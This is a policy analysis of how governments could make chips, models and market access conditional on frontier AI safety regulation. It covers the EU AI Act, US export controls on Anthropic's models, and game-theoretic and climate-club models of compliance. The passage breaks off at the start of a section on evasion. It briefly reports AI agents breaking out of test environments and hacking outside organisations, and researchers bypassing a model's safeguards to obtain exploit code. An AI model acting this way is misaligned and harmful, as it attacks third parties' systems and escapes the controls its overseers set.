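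There has been some diplomatic progress. Later that month, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the two governments had held a dialogue on AI even as President Trump publicly rejected guardrails. *China built an AI empire for the global south* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reported that the G20's innovation ministers, including China's representatives, also agreed on a statement in September. But the statement supported pro-innovation policy and workforce development, which are much easier to agree on than limits.

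### Clubs of like-minded states

Some critics doubt that governments should build a single body. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* calls efforts to consolidate AI governance premature and argues for many overlapping coalitions that can respond faster. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, describes the United States as aggressively dismissing global governance of AI. An IAIO would be hard to start without the United States, which hosts most of the leading developers.

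A smaller group of countries could begin sooner. Trager and colleagues note that aligned states would share secrets more readily and trust one another's judgement more when they didn't share them. But countries outside the club would have less reason to see its standards as legitimate or follow them. Trager and colleagues suggest that a club could apply stricter rules on top of a global minimum, or start small and expand.

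Amodei's coalition of democracies is a club of this kind, and Belfield's chip agreement could begin as one. The main proposals compare as follows:

| Proposal | What would be denied | To whom | Who would judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAIO (Trager and colleagues) | Sales of AI and goods made with it, and supplies of chips and models | Countries without a certificate | The IAIO, by reviewing national regulators |
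| Belfield | Advanced chips | States without certified regulation | An international AI agency |
| Ho and colleagues | Undecided, possibly shared access to advanced AI | Countries that stay out | A new governance organisation |
| Faveri and colleagues | Easier market entry | AI systems without a certificate | Accredited private certifiers |
| Shankar | Advanced AI or cloud computing | Countries where its use seems too risky | G7 governments |
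| Wagman | Market access and cooperation | Companies and states that fail | Panels of public and private experts |
| Amodei | Chips and critical components | Countries outside the coalition | The coalition's members |

Governments have formed AI clubs, but these are not built around a safety certificate. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which is based in China and does not include the United States. In November, the United States and eight partners agreed to protect AI technologies and supply networks from risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*.

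Rivalry between such clubs would make it harder for either to insist on safety. Chatham House observes that many countries in the Global South care more about getting infrastructure, training data and computing power than about writing their own rules. If one club refused such a country because its regulator was weak, the other could recruit it by offering chips.

Countries without leading developers might also form a club of buyers. In Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, Eileen Donahoe argues that middle powers and developing countries could use their pooled resources and market influence to shape AI safety. They could, for example, refuse to buy models from any country without a certified regulator, including the United States and China. That would put pressure on the countries where most of the danger comes from, but the buyers would have to go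 without some of the best models until those countries complied.

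## What can be withheld today

Governments can already cut AI developers off from customers or chips, or bar them from serving foreign users, without waiting for the international bodies that researchers have proposed. The European Commission can order a dangerous model off the EU market. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement that took two leading models offline worldwide. But none of these powers depends on how well a foreign government regulates its AI developers, and several come with conditions that have little to do with safety.

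### European customers

The EU's AI Act covers any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. Developers must keep technical documentation, publish a summary of their training data and have a copyright policy, with some exceptions for open-source models. If a model poses systemic risk, its developer must also test it, reduce the risk, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

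These duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict sales of a model or require the developer to withdraw it. It can fine a developer that breaks the rules up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

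Exclusion could cost a developer far more than a fine. Suppose a company sells €20 billion of AI services a year, a fifth of it in the EU. The largest fine would be €600 million, but losing the European market would cost the company €4 billion in sales each year. But the Commission's power applies to individual models, so the loss would be smaller if customers could switch to the company's older ones.

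So far the Commission has used only the mildest of these powers. In October 2026 its AI Office sent requests for information to leading developers (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). It asked how they secure their models, whether outsiders evaluate the models and how the companies monitor the models' use. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient.

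AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments that summer. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's got into the systems of three other organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission may open formal investigations in December or January. In early December a spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. Neither company had paid a fine or lost European sales over the incidents.

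The two cases will test whether a product law can govern what happens inside a laboratory. The Act exempts research and testing that take place before a model goes on sale, and some lawyers think this leaves the Commission with no power over either incident. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. If the lawyers are right, the EU could ban a model from sale but couldn't stop its developer from running it carelessly during testing. A frontier safety standard would have to cover the period before sale, because a model can attack someone's computers while it is still being tested.

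The Commission also judges developers one at a time. An American company gets no easier access to the European market if the United States regulates it well. In data protection, by contrast, the Commission decides whether another country's laws protect personal data adequately, and if they do, companies can send data there without extra safeguards. Similar decisions for AI would turn the Act into a form of jurisdictional certification, but the EU would probably need new legislation before it could make them.

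### Voluntary review in the United States

The United States has no equivalent power to keep an unsafe model from American customers. Its main policy is *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. An earlier version allowed 90 days, according to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

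The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the order covers, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Those tests address only one of the four dangers on Amodei's list. The order also gives officials no authority to require developers to get a licence or approval before releasing a model.

In July the government was negotiating more detailed standards with AI companies, according to *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026). The standards would set benchmarks and timelines for releases and clarify who could use new models in the United States and abroad. If the government decided which foreign users got access, it could in principle favour those in countries with good regulators.

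The White House chose to keep its framework for reviewing AI models secret. Only participating companies would know the details, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). In September, a coalition letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged the president to release it. A foreign government can't write a law to match a standard without seeing it. FATF publishes its criteria, so a country at least knows what it has to fix. There may still be good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret, since publishing them could help a developer or an attacker prepare for them.

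Demis Hassabis proposed a stronger system in July 2026 that would make review a condition of sale. A developer that skipped review would lose American customers. If the rule covered every frontier model sold in the United States, it would apply to foreign developers too. Officials couldn't base it on the June order, so Congress would probably have to pass a law.

A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework covering catastrophic risks and to undergo an independent audit every year, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor the bill, which the House referred to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). If it passed, an international body would have an American system of oversight to review. But Duball reports in *White House, major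 AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump opposes federal legislation and Congress is at an impasse.

At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether the models act as intended). They also agreed to independent audits and to reviews by a committee of each company's board. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it included no means of enforcement.

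In December the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The controls are meant to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company that misses a deadline keeps its customers and its chips, so these commitments do not yet make market access conditional.

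### Access to American and Chinese models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations for defending computer systems. Three days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide either version to any foreign national, including Anthropic employees in the United States.

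Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the government's concern. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans.

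The department had sent an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The department has often used such letters to stop chip companies from supplying particular customers in China, but never so broadly, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited two legal provisions. One is a regulation on exports that could help military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Yet the department applied it to people of every foreign nationality and didn't explain what military use it wanted to prevent. The other, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

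It is unclear whether either provision applies. When someone in London sends Fable 5 a question, they receive an answer but not the model, so Anthropic might not be exporting anything. The *Harvard Law Review* essay notes that the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules and has said that potential access to a technology doesn't count as releasing it.

The department could reply that access to a model can be almost as useful as a copy. A foreign lab can send the model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. According to the essay, this argument probably wouldn't be enough. Programmers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the department's rules don't treat giving a foreigner that version inside the United States as an export.

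Nobody has settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the government on 23 June but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). A bill that the House passed in January would give the department clear authority over remote access to items already under its export rules. The bill then went to the Senate, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. It would help most with chips that foreigners rent over the internet, since the rules clearly cover the chips themselves.

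On 26 June the department let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after the letter, once Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 returned the next day.

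The suspension quickly changed a developer's behaviour. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The company also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, share information about ways to bypass those safeguards, and provide computing power for government tests.

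The suspension may not have made anyone much safer. Anthropic, which had an interest in playing down the danger, found that every other model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the vulnerability. If that is right, an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 for those 18 days could have used another model, and the new filter protects only against misuse of Fable 5.

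The episode also put pressure on other developers. At a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, was asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate. He said companies now knew that the government had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models (S&P Global, 2026). The government also asked OpenAI to restrict its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to DW. Developers may be free to skip the review in the June order, but they have reason to fear the consequences of skipping it.

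Anthropic had a particular reason to distrust the process. Officials had already designated it a supply chain risk and barred defence contractors from dealing with it, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

The suspension put no comparable pressure on foreign governments. It affected users in Britain and Japan as much as users in China, and none of the three countries could have regained access by passing a safety law. A coalition could instead block only users in countries without a certificate. This would be easier than checking each person's nationality, because companies usually know which country a customer pays from, although customers can disguise it.

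China proposed export controls of its own in October 2026. The draft lists 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas. But the draft doesn't cover foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website, an app or a programming interface, and it exempts technology already released as open source.

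China would therefore not restrict the kind of access that the United States cut off in June. Its commerce ministry says one aim is to prevent misuse, so the controls have some connection with safety. But a foreign government could not gain better access by improving its regulation. The exemption for technology that is already public is hard to avoid, since nobody can recall an open-weight model. Reddie makes the same point about American export rules.

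### Advanced chips

Governments have more leverage over foreign countries through chips than through models, because a country needs chips to train or run its own models. American law covers many chips that never pass through the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, the Commerce Department can require a licence for a chip made in Taiwan if the factory used American technology. Cremean (2026) describes the rule as an extension of the department's other powers to control exports based on who will use them and how. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control other parts of the supply chain, including the machines that make the most advanced chips.

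In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that divided countries into three tiers of access to advanced chips. The United States and 18 close allies faced few limits. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could get almost none. Most other countries could each import about 50,000 chips over several years, not counting small orders.

A government in this middle tier could double its limit to about 100,000 chips by agreeing to align its export controls and technology security with those of the United States. A company could get a separate allowance by showing that it protected its data centres from intruders, vetted its staff and reported on where its chips were. The United States came closer than any other government to the system that Belfield and LawAI propose, because countries would have received chips on terms it announced in advance.

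The terms were mainly meant to keep chips and models out of rivals' hands. They overlapped with a safety standard in one respect, because a data centre that is hard to break into is also a safer place to keep model weights. But they did not require countries to set up an AI regulator or companies to test their models for dangerous abilities.

The limit was also too loose to keep a country from training a powerful model. In 58 days, 50,000 chips running at 400 trillion operations a second each could reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations that GCSP suggested. A government would have had to gather its whole allowance of chips in one place and run them without interruption, which would have been difficult but not impossible.

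The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. The Commerce Department said the rule "would have stifled American innovation". Earlier restrictions on sales to China and some other countries remained, and the department then handled large sales case by case. In November 2025 it approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips each to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. In January 2026 it began to consider sales to China of the H200, a somewhat older Nvidia chip. The conditions included a limit on volume and tests by an independent American laboratory, which would check the chips but not any model trained on them.

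A country can't easily plan around terms like these. It might take three years to hire engineers and build a competent AI regulator, but the tier rule lasted only four months. FATF's lists, by contrast, have outlasted many governments. Reddie says American controls on AI exports to China have swung between extremes. If a president can sell chips to an uncertified country as part of a trade deal, its government has little reason to earn a certificate.

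Enforcement has also been uneven. S&P Global reports that, as of July 2026, the Commerce Department had not added anyone to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. The department's export control bureau meanwhile asked Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. More inspectors would help curb smuggling, but the conditions they enforce would still not cover how buyers train or test their models.

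Allied governments cooperate on chip supplies. The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs stresses trusted partners, economic security and innovation. The nine-government accord of November 2026 focuses on risks involving China. These groups could one day add a safety condition, and their members already control much of what they would need to withhold, but they formed for a different purpose.

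### Money and insurance

Frontier developers need enormous sums to build data centres, so a bank or stock exchange that insisted on safety could have a lot of influence, but it is hard to find one that does. Loan terms are usually private, and some lenders may ask about safety without disclosing it, but they have no recognised frontier safety standard to write into a contract.

Stock markets make companies disclose risks, but a company that describes a danger accurately can still sell its shares without doing anything about it. Anthropic's prospectus for its share offering warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", as Duball describes. It added that the ability of AI systems to act on their own could increase the harm caused by errors, misalignment or security failures. An investor who read this could offer less for the shares or decide not to buy them.

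Insurers have more reason to care, because they pay when something goes wrong. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack. If courts made developers pay for such incidents, an insurer might refuse cover to a company that failed an audit. In the United States, however, some insurers have started to exclude damage caused by generative AI from ordinary business policies, which removes their reason to inspect the developer.

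A few specialist insurers link cover to safety. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, audits AI agents against its own standard and offers insurance for those that pass. Its work mainly concerns businesses' losses from using agents, such as those caused by leaked data or faulty advice. A catastrophe caused by a frontier model could cost more than any insurer or developer could pay, so neither would have a financial reason to prevent the harm beyond what it could pay for.

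### Which powers could support a safety standard

| What could be withheld | Who controls it | Condition today | Does the condition concern frontier safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European customers | European Commission | Developers must assess and reduce systemic risk | Yes |
| American customers | No agency has clear authority | None, because review is voluntary | The voluntary review covers cyberattacks |
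| American models | US Commerce Department | Licences for foreign users, imposed on Anthropic in June 2026 and since lifted | It did in June, though the letter gave few details |
| Chinese models | Chinese commerce ministry | Licences to deploy restricted models abroad, in draft | Partly |
| Advanced chips | US Commerce Department and allied governments | Secure data centres, reporting and limits on sales to rivals | Only in protecting models from theft |
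| Loans, shares and insurance | Private firms and financial regulators | Mainly disclosure of risks | Rarely |

The AI Act is the best starting point, because its conditions are public, legally binding and about safety. Other countries could build on it without certifying one another's regulators. If Japan, South Korea and Britain adopted the same duties and accepted the Commission's evaluations, a developer that failed an evaluation would lose customers in those countries as well as in the EU. But like other conditions on firms, this would not affect countries whose developers sell only at home.

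Chips would be a better way to reach those countries, but the US government has the most control over them, and the United States has no mandatory safety standard of its own. American officials would have to deny chips to other countries for lacking a kind of regulator that the United States also lacks. The EU has a standard but can withhold few chips, although the Dutch government controls exports of the machines that make the most advanced ones. Withholding those machines would work slowly, since existing factories would keep producing chips for years.

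Withholding access to American models would be a weaker threat against China, which has leading models of its own. It might persuade smaller countries that depend on American AI services, but few of them have frontier developers to regulate. The legal basis would also need to be much stronger than it was in June, because otherwise a government that lost access could wait for a court to restore it.

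Congress could address several of these problems at once. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argues that the United States should have a permanent agency to review frontier models, with legal powers suited to emergencies and safeguards against capture by industry. He also wants allies to work towards recognising one another's reviews. That would give the United States a standard it could fairly ask others to meet, and the Commerce Department could then make chip licences depend on meeting it.

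Banks and insurers would probably have to come last. A lender can't refuse money to a company for failing a safety audit until there is an audit that the lender trusts. The auditors that the six American companies have promised to hire could eventually provide one, but only if the companies let lenders see the results.

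## When losing access outweighs the cost of complying

Governments could require other countries to meet a safety standard in exchange for access to the chips and customers they already control. Another government's decision to adopt the standard would depend on what it stood to lose by refusing and by complying. Besides the money needed to comply, a country that leads in AI may fear that the standard would slow its own developers while a rival's carried on.

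### A simple model

A government that weighs only its own country's costs and benefits will comply when

p × s × (1 − d) × V > C

V is the yearly value of everything the coalition's conditions could cover, such as imported chips, AI services bought abroad and foreign sales by the country's own AI firms. The coalition controls a share s of that value. If it withholds its share, the country can replace a fraction d of what it loses by turning to other suppliers or customers. The chance that the coalition both catches a violation and cuts the country off is p. C is the yearly cost of complying, including any strategic advantage the country gives up.

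The smallest coalition share that makes a country comply is therefore C ÷ (p × (1 − d) × V). If that share is more than 100 percent, no coalition is big enough.

### Three invented countries

The numbers below are made up to show how the model works.

| | Small economy that buys all its AI abroad | Mid-sized state that hosts foreign data centres | Frontier power with a large home market |
|---|---|---|---|
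| Yearly value of access (V) | $2 billion | $10 billion | $200 billion |
| Fraction it can replace (d) | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| Chance of losing access (p) | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Yearly cost of complying (C) | $30 million | $1.5 billion | $120 billion |
| Smallest coalition share | 3% | 50% | 240%, so none is enough |

The small economy has no frontier developers to restrain. To comply, it needs a law and a modest regulator, and it would lose far more if its banks and hospitals couldn't use foreign models. Even if its compliance costs rose thirtyfold, a large enough coalition could still persuade it to comply.

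The mid-sized state would give up more by complying. It would have to inspect its data centres and turn away customers who refused to say what they were training. It would comply if the coalition controlled half of what it needs, which a group that included the main chip-producing countries might do. But if a rival supplier could replace 70 percent of what the state lost, it would comply only if the coalition controlled everything it needs.

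Complying would cost the frontier power $120 billion a year, of which $20 billion is the direct cost and $100 billion is the value its government places on staying ahead. If the direct cost were the only one, a coalition with 40 percent of the relevant trade would be enough to secure compliance. But because the government also values its lead, even a coalition that controlled all the trade would fail unless that value fell below $30 billion.

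Conditional access puts the most pressure on states that depend on other countries' AI and the least on states that build frontier systems. Different numbers would move the thresholds, but this order would be hard to reverse. This is a serious weakness, since most of the danger comes from the states that face the least pressure. Pressure on dependent states is still useful because it leaves developers fewer places to go to escape strict rules at home.

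### Whether the coalition would carry out the threat

A country can break the standard openly and still keep its market access if the coalition's members don't want to bear the cost of enforcement. Suppose a foreign model is worth $8 billion a year more to a member's economy than the next-best one, and refusing it would reduce the member's expected harm by $3 billion a year. The member would lose $5 billion a year by enforcing the rule. The foreign government can do the same calculation, so it would have little reason to believe a threat to refuse the model.

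If the mid-sized state thought it had only a 10 percent chance of losing access, its expected loss would be at most $600 million a year. It would then ignore even a coalition that controlled everything it needed.

Making the penalty harsher may not help. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that punishments usually become less credible as they become more severe. His example is the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, which let countries trade permits to emit greenhouse gases and let members suspend a country that broke the rules from this trade. Suspending a large seller would have raised permit prices for the countries that needed to buy them, so those countries had reason to object. Similarly, a coalition that banned one of the few leading AI models would leave its own firms with less choice and probably higher prices.

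Barrett thinks countries believed the Montreal Protocol's threat to restrict trade because its members would gain from carrying it out. The restrictions would have kept production of the banned chemicals from moving to countries outside the treaty. Some members of an AI coalition would have a similar interest. If their own developers had to pay for testing and security, those members would benefit from keeping out cheaper models from developers that didn't.

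A ban on foreign models is more believable from a country with its own developers than from one without. A ban on chip exports is harder to justify commercially, since chipmakers lose a customer. The United States has restricted chip sales to China anyway, which shows that a government will accept such losses to hold back a rival. It might not accept them to punish a friendly country for having a weak AI regulator.

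Large countries can also retaliate. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports that China answered American tariffs in 2025 with export controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. The controls also reduced supplies to other countries. In September 2026 the White House was still trying to restore shipments to levels it considered appropriate. A coalition that refused Chinese models would have to expect similar retaliation, whereas the small economy in the table could do little to retaliate.

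Barrett warns that adding penalties to a treaty can lead governments to weaken its obligations so that nobody has to impose the penalties. Members of an AI coalition could do this by certifying any country that had passed a safety law.

### How each new member adds pressure

When a country joins the coalition, those still outside lose access to another market and have one fewer place to find replacements. The coalition's share, s, therefore rises, and the replaceable fraction, d, falls.

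Suppose the coalition controls 40 percent of what the mid-sized state needs, and the state could replace half of that. Its expected loss is $1 billion a year, less than the $1.5 billion it would pay to comply, so it stays out. After other countries join, the coalition controls 60 percent, and the state could replace only 30 percent of that. Its expected loss rises to $2.1 billion, so it joins too, which makes staying out more expensive for the next country.

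The tipping point is when joining becomes the better choice. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes how this worked under the Montreal Protocol, where the refrigerant market open to non-members shrank as more countries signed.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, worked out where the tipping point lies when countries can retaliate. In their model, members of an agreement pay for something that benefits every country, such as lower emissions, and put tariffs on countries that don't join. Those countries put tariffs on the members in return. With N identical countries, joining pays once the number of other members is greater than

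(N − 1) ÷ 2 + F ÷ (2 × T)

F is what a country saves by not contributing, and T is what it gains from free trade with one other country compared with a tariff war. With five countries and F equal to 3, joining is worthwhile once three of the others have joined if T is 3, or once all four have joined if T is 1. If F is more than T multiplied by the number of other countries, joining is never worthwhile. This could be the case for a frontier power that places a high value on its lead.

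Because F and T are both positive, the tipping point is always more than half of the other countries. A government that thinks each other country is equally likely to join or stay out will therefore find it safer to stay out, even if every country would be better off if they all joined.

Barrett and Dannenberg tested this with students playing for money in groups of five. In one version, any one player could make trade conditional for the whole group, and nobody had to promise to contribute. In the other, the condition took effect only if the number of players who voted for it reached the tipping point, and those players then had to contribute.

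When the gains from trade were low, all 20 groups in the first version tried the condition, but fewer than half managed to cooperate. In the second version, three-quarters of the groups tried it, and cooperation almost never broke down. After a failure, groups in the first version either kept failing or gave up on the condition in 15 of 18 cases.

An AI coalition could copy the second version. Its treaty would require members to cut off trade with outsiders only once enough countries had joined to make staying out costly. The coalition would need to count market share as well as members, because AI markets are much less equal than the groups in the experiment. Twenty countries that make no chips and have few customers would put less pressure on outsiders than the United States alone.

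### What the climate models found

*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) quantified a similar idea. It modelled a club whose members each charge emitters at least an agreed price per ton of carbon dioxide and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The model divided the world into 15 regions, none of which joined when there was no tariff.

| Agreed carbon price per ton | Result |
|---|---|
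| $12.50 or $25 | Every region joined with a tariff of 2% or more |
| $50 | A tariff of 5% or more achieved over 90% of the possible gains |
| $100 | Some regions stayed out even with a 10% tariff |

The $100 target did badly because cutting emissions gets much more expensive as the target rises, while the tariff stays the same. At medium tariff rates, so many regions chose to pay the tariff that the world's average carbon price was lower than with a $50 target.

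A frontier AI standard could fail in the same way. Many governments might accept mandatory testing and incident reports. If the standard also required developers to hold back their best models, the countries with those developers might leave the coalition, which would then lose the testing as well.

Canada joined in 88 percent of the versions with a tariff, while South Africa joined in 45 percent. South Africa's economy emits a lot of carbon for its size, so a carbon price costs it more. Similarly, an AI standard would cost most in a country with many frontier developers.

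Nordhaus calculates that, with a carbon price of $25 and the other rich countries already in the club, joining would leave the United States $8.2 billion a year worse off if there were no tariff. With a 4 percent tariff on non-members, joining would leave it $44.1 billion better off. Only $15.6 billion of that $52.3 billion difference comes from avoiding other countries' tariffs. The other $36.7 billion comes from charging tariffs on countries still outside the club.

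A government that refuses to sell chips or buy a model collects no tariff revenue by doing so. Without that revenue, the United States would still gain from joining the climate club, but by only $7.4 billion a year. If enforcement cost more than that, the United States would stay out. An AI coalition would therefore find it easier to sustain tariffs on uncertified countries' goods than bans, though tariffs would leave the dangerous models on sale.

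Nordhaus assumes that countries outside the club agree not to retaliate, which is hard to imagine in a dispute over AI. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, dropped that assumption and looked for the highest carbon price at which every country would still join. With the EU and the United States as founders, that price was $53 a ton, and global emissions fell by 18.6 percent. Adding China as a founder raised the price to $89 and the emissions cut to 28 percent.

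A club can therefore survive the threat of retaliation, at least in a simulation, but how much it can demand depends on who starts it. For AI, the two most valuable founders would be the two countries whose developers most need regulating. The climate results may also be too optimistic for AI, because they are based on the assumption that governments try to maximise national income. A government that sees AI as a contest for military power might accept a large loss of income to stay ahead.

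### What delay does to the threat

In the model so far, a country loses access as soon as it breaks the standard. But FATF takes about three years to go from starting an evaluation to grey-listing a country.

Suppose a government plans five years ahead and the coalition takes three years to cut it off. If the government ignores the standard, it saves five years of compliance costs and bears two years of penalties. The yearly penalty would have to be two and a half times as large to have the same effect as an immediate cutoff. The small economy would still comply, because the coalition would need to account for only 8 percent of its trade instead of 3 percent. For the mid-sized state, the required share rises from 50 to 125 percent, so the threat stops working.

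AI developers often lead their rivals by only months. A developer could train and release several generations of models before a process like FATF's reached a decision. Its government might also expect the lead to make the country rich or powerful enough to withstand the eventual penalty.

Governments can move faster than this. The US Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 three days after its release. A coalition could likewise suspend access first and hold a full review afterwards. But a suspension based on little evidence is easier to abuse, and FATF's lists are influential partly because its reviews are thorough.

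Even a fast trade ban can't undo the harm if thieves copy an AI system's weights or someone uses the system to start an epidemic. The threat of a ban helps only if it changes what the government does beforehand. In the model, a government also ignores harm to other countries, so it may knowingly accept a small risk of a global disaster for a large national gain.

Conditions on new chips avoid part of this problem because a country must qualify before receiving them, but chips it already owns would keep working.

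Wagman's proposal to slow development when agreed warning signs appear is another way to act before the damage occurs, but experiments on climate tipping points give some reason for caution. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, groups had to contribute enough money to avoid a catastrophic threshold without knowing exactly where it was. They didn't contribute enough to be certain of avoiding it, and the results suggested that an early warning doesn't guarantee that a group will stop short of the threshold. Governments that saw a warning sign might also disagree about how close the danger was, and each would still want the others to slow down first.

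### What could move a frontier power

No country makes the most advanced chips by itself. If the hypothetical frontier power could replace only 10 percent of what the coalition withheld, and faced an 80 percent chance of losing access, a coalition with 83 percent of the relevant trade could make it comply. Chip dependence can therefore make enforcement possible, though still very difficult.

The threat of losing access would be hard to use against the United States or China, the two frontier AI powers. The United States relies on chip factories in Taiwan and chipmaking machines from the Netherlands, but those governments rely on the United States for their security and are unlikely to cut it off. China already can't buy many of the best chips, so a coalition has less left to withhold. An offer to restore some sales in return for verified safety rules might work better, but American officials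 would worry that the chips would help China catch up.

Frontier developers also need foreign revenue to pay for their data centres. A company that loses foreign sales can lobby its government for the rules that would restore them, even though the government may not care much about the sales themselves. Trade threats have worked on the United States in this way before. Barrett recounts how the EU responded to American steel tariffs, which the World Trade Organization had ruled illegal, by preparing tariffs on politically sensitive products. These included citrus fruit from Florida, a state that had been closely contested in the 2000 presidential election. President George W. Bush dropped the steel tariffs in December 2003, shortly before the EU's were due to start. But giving up protection for steelmakers was a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead in AI would be.

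Foreign customers may have more influence on developers than on their governments. A company doesn't count the loss of a national strategic advantage as its own loss the way its government does. Suppose a company would lose €4 billion of European sales a year and could meet the EU's standard for €500 million. It would probably comply even if its government had refused to adopt the standard. Like other conditions on firms, though, this pressure reaches only developers that sell abroad.

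An understanding between the United States and China would do the most to encourage compliance, because it would reduce the main cost of complying. Wagman argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also restrained. If both slowed down, neither would lose much ground to the other. If an understanding cut the strategic cost in the hypothetical case from $100 billion to $10 billion a year, a coalition controlling 60 percent of the relevant trade would be enough to make the frontier power comply.

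As first steps, the United States and China agreed at their September 2026 summit to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to Wu. In November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

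None of this limits what either country's developers can build. Before the summit, the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* advised readers to keep expectations low, and quoted Trump's post that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A president who believes that is likely to consider slowing down worse than any plausible loss of trade. If the two countries did agree on limits, though, they could use their joint control of chips and models to get almost everyone else to join.

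## How an AI access regime could be evaded

A government can keep its market access by passing a safety law and not enforcing it. If it loses access anyway, its developers can buy smuggled chips, rent computing power in another country, copy a foreign model or move abroad. Some developers don't need foreign customers because they build models for their own use or for a military.

### Rules that nobody applies

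*Do Things Fall Apart?* (Azinge-Egbiri, Malala and Masciandaro, 2024) argues that publicly listing countries to shame their governments into reform occasionally leads them to comply only superficially with the Financial Action Task Force's rules, just to get off the list.

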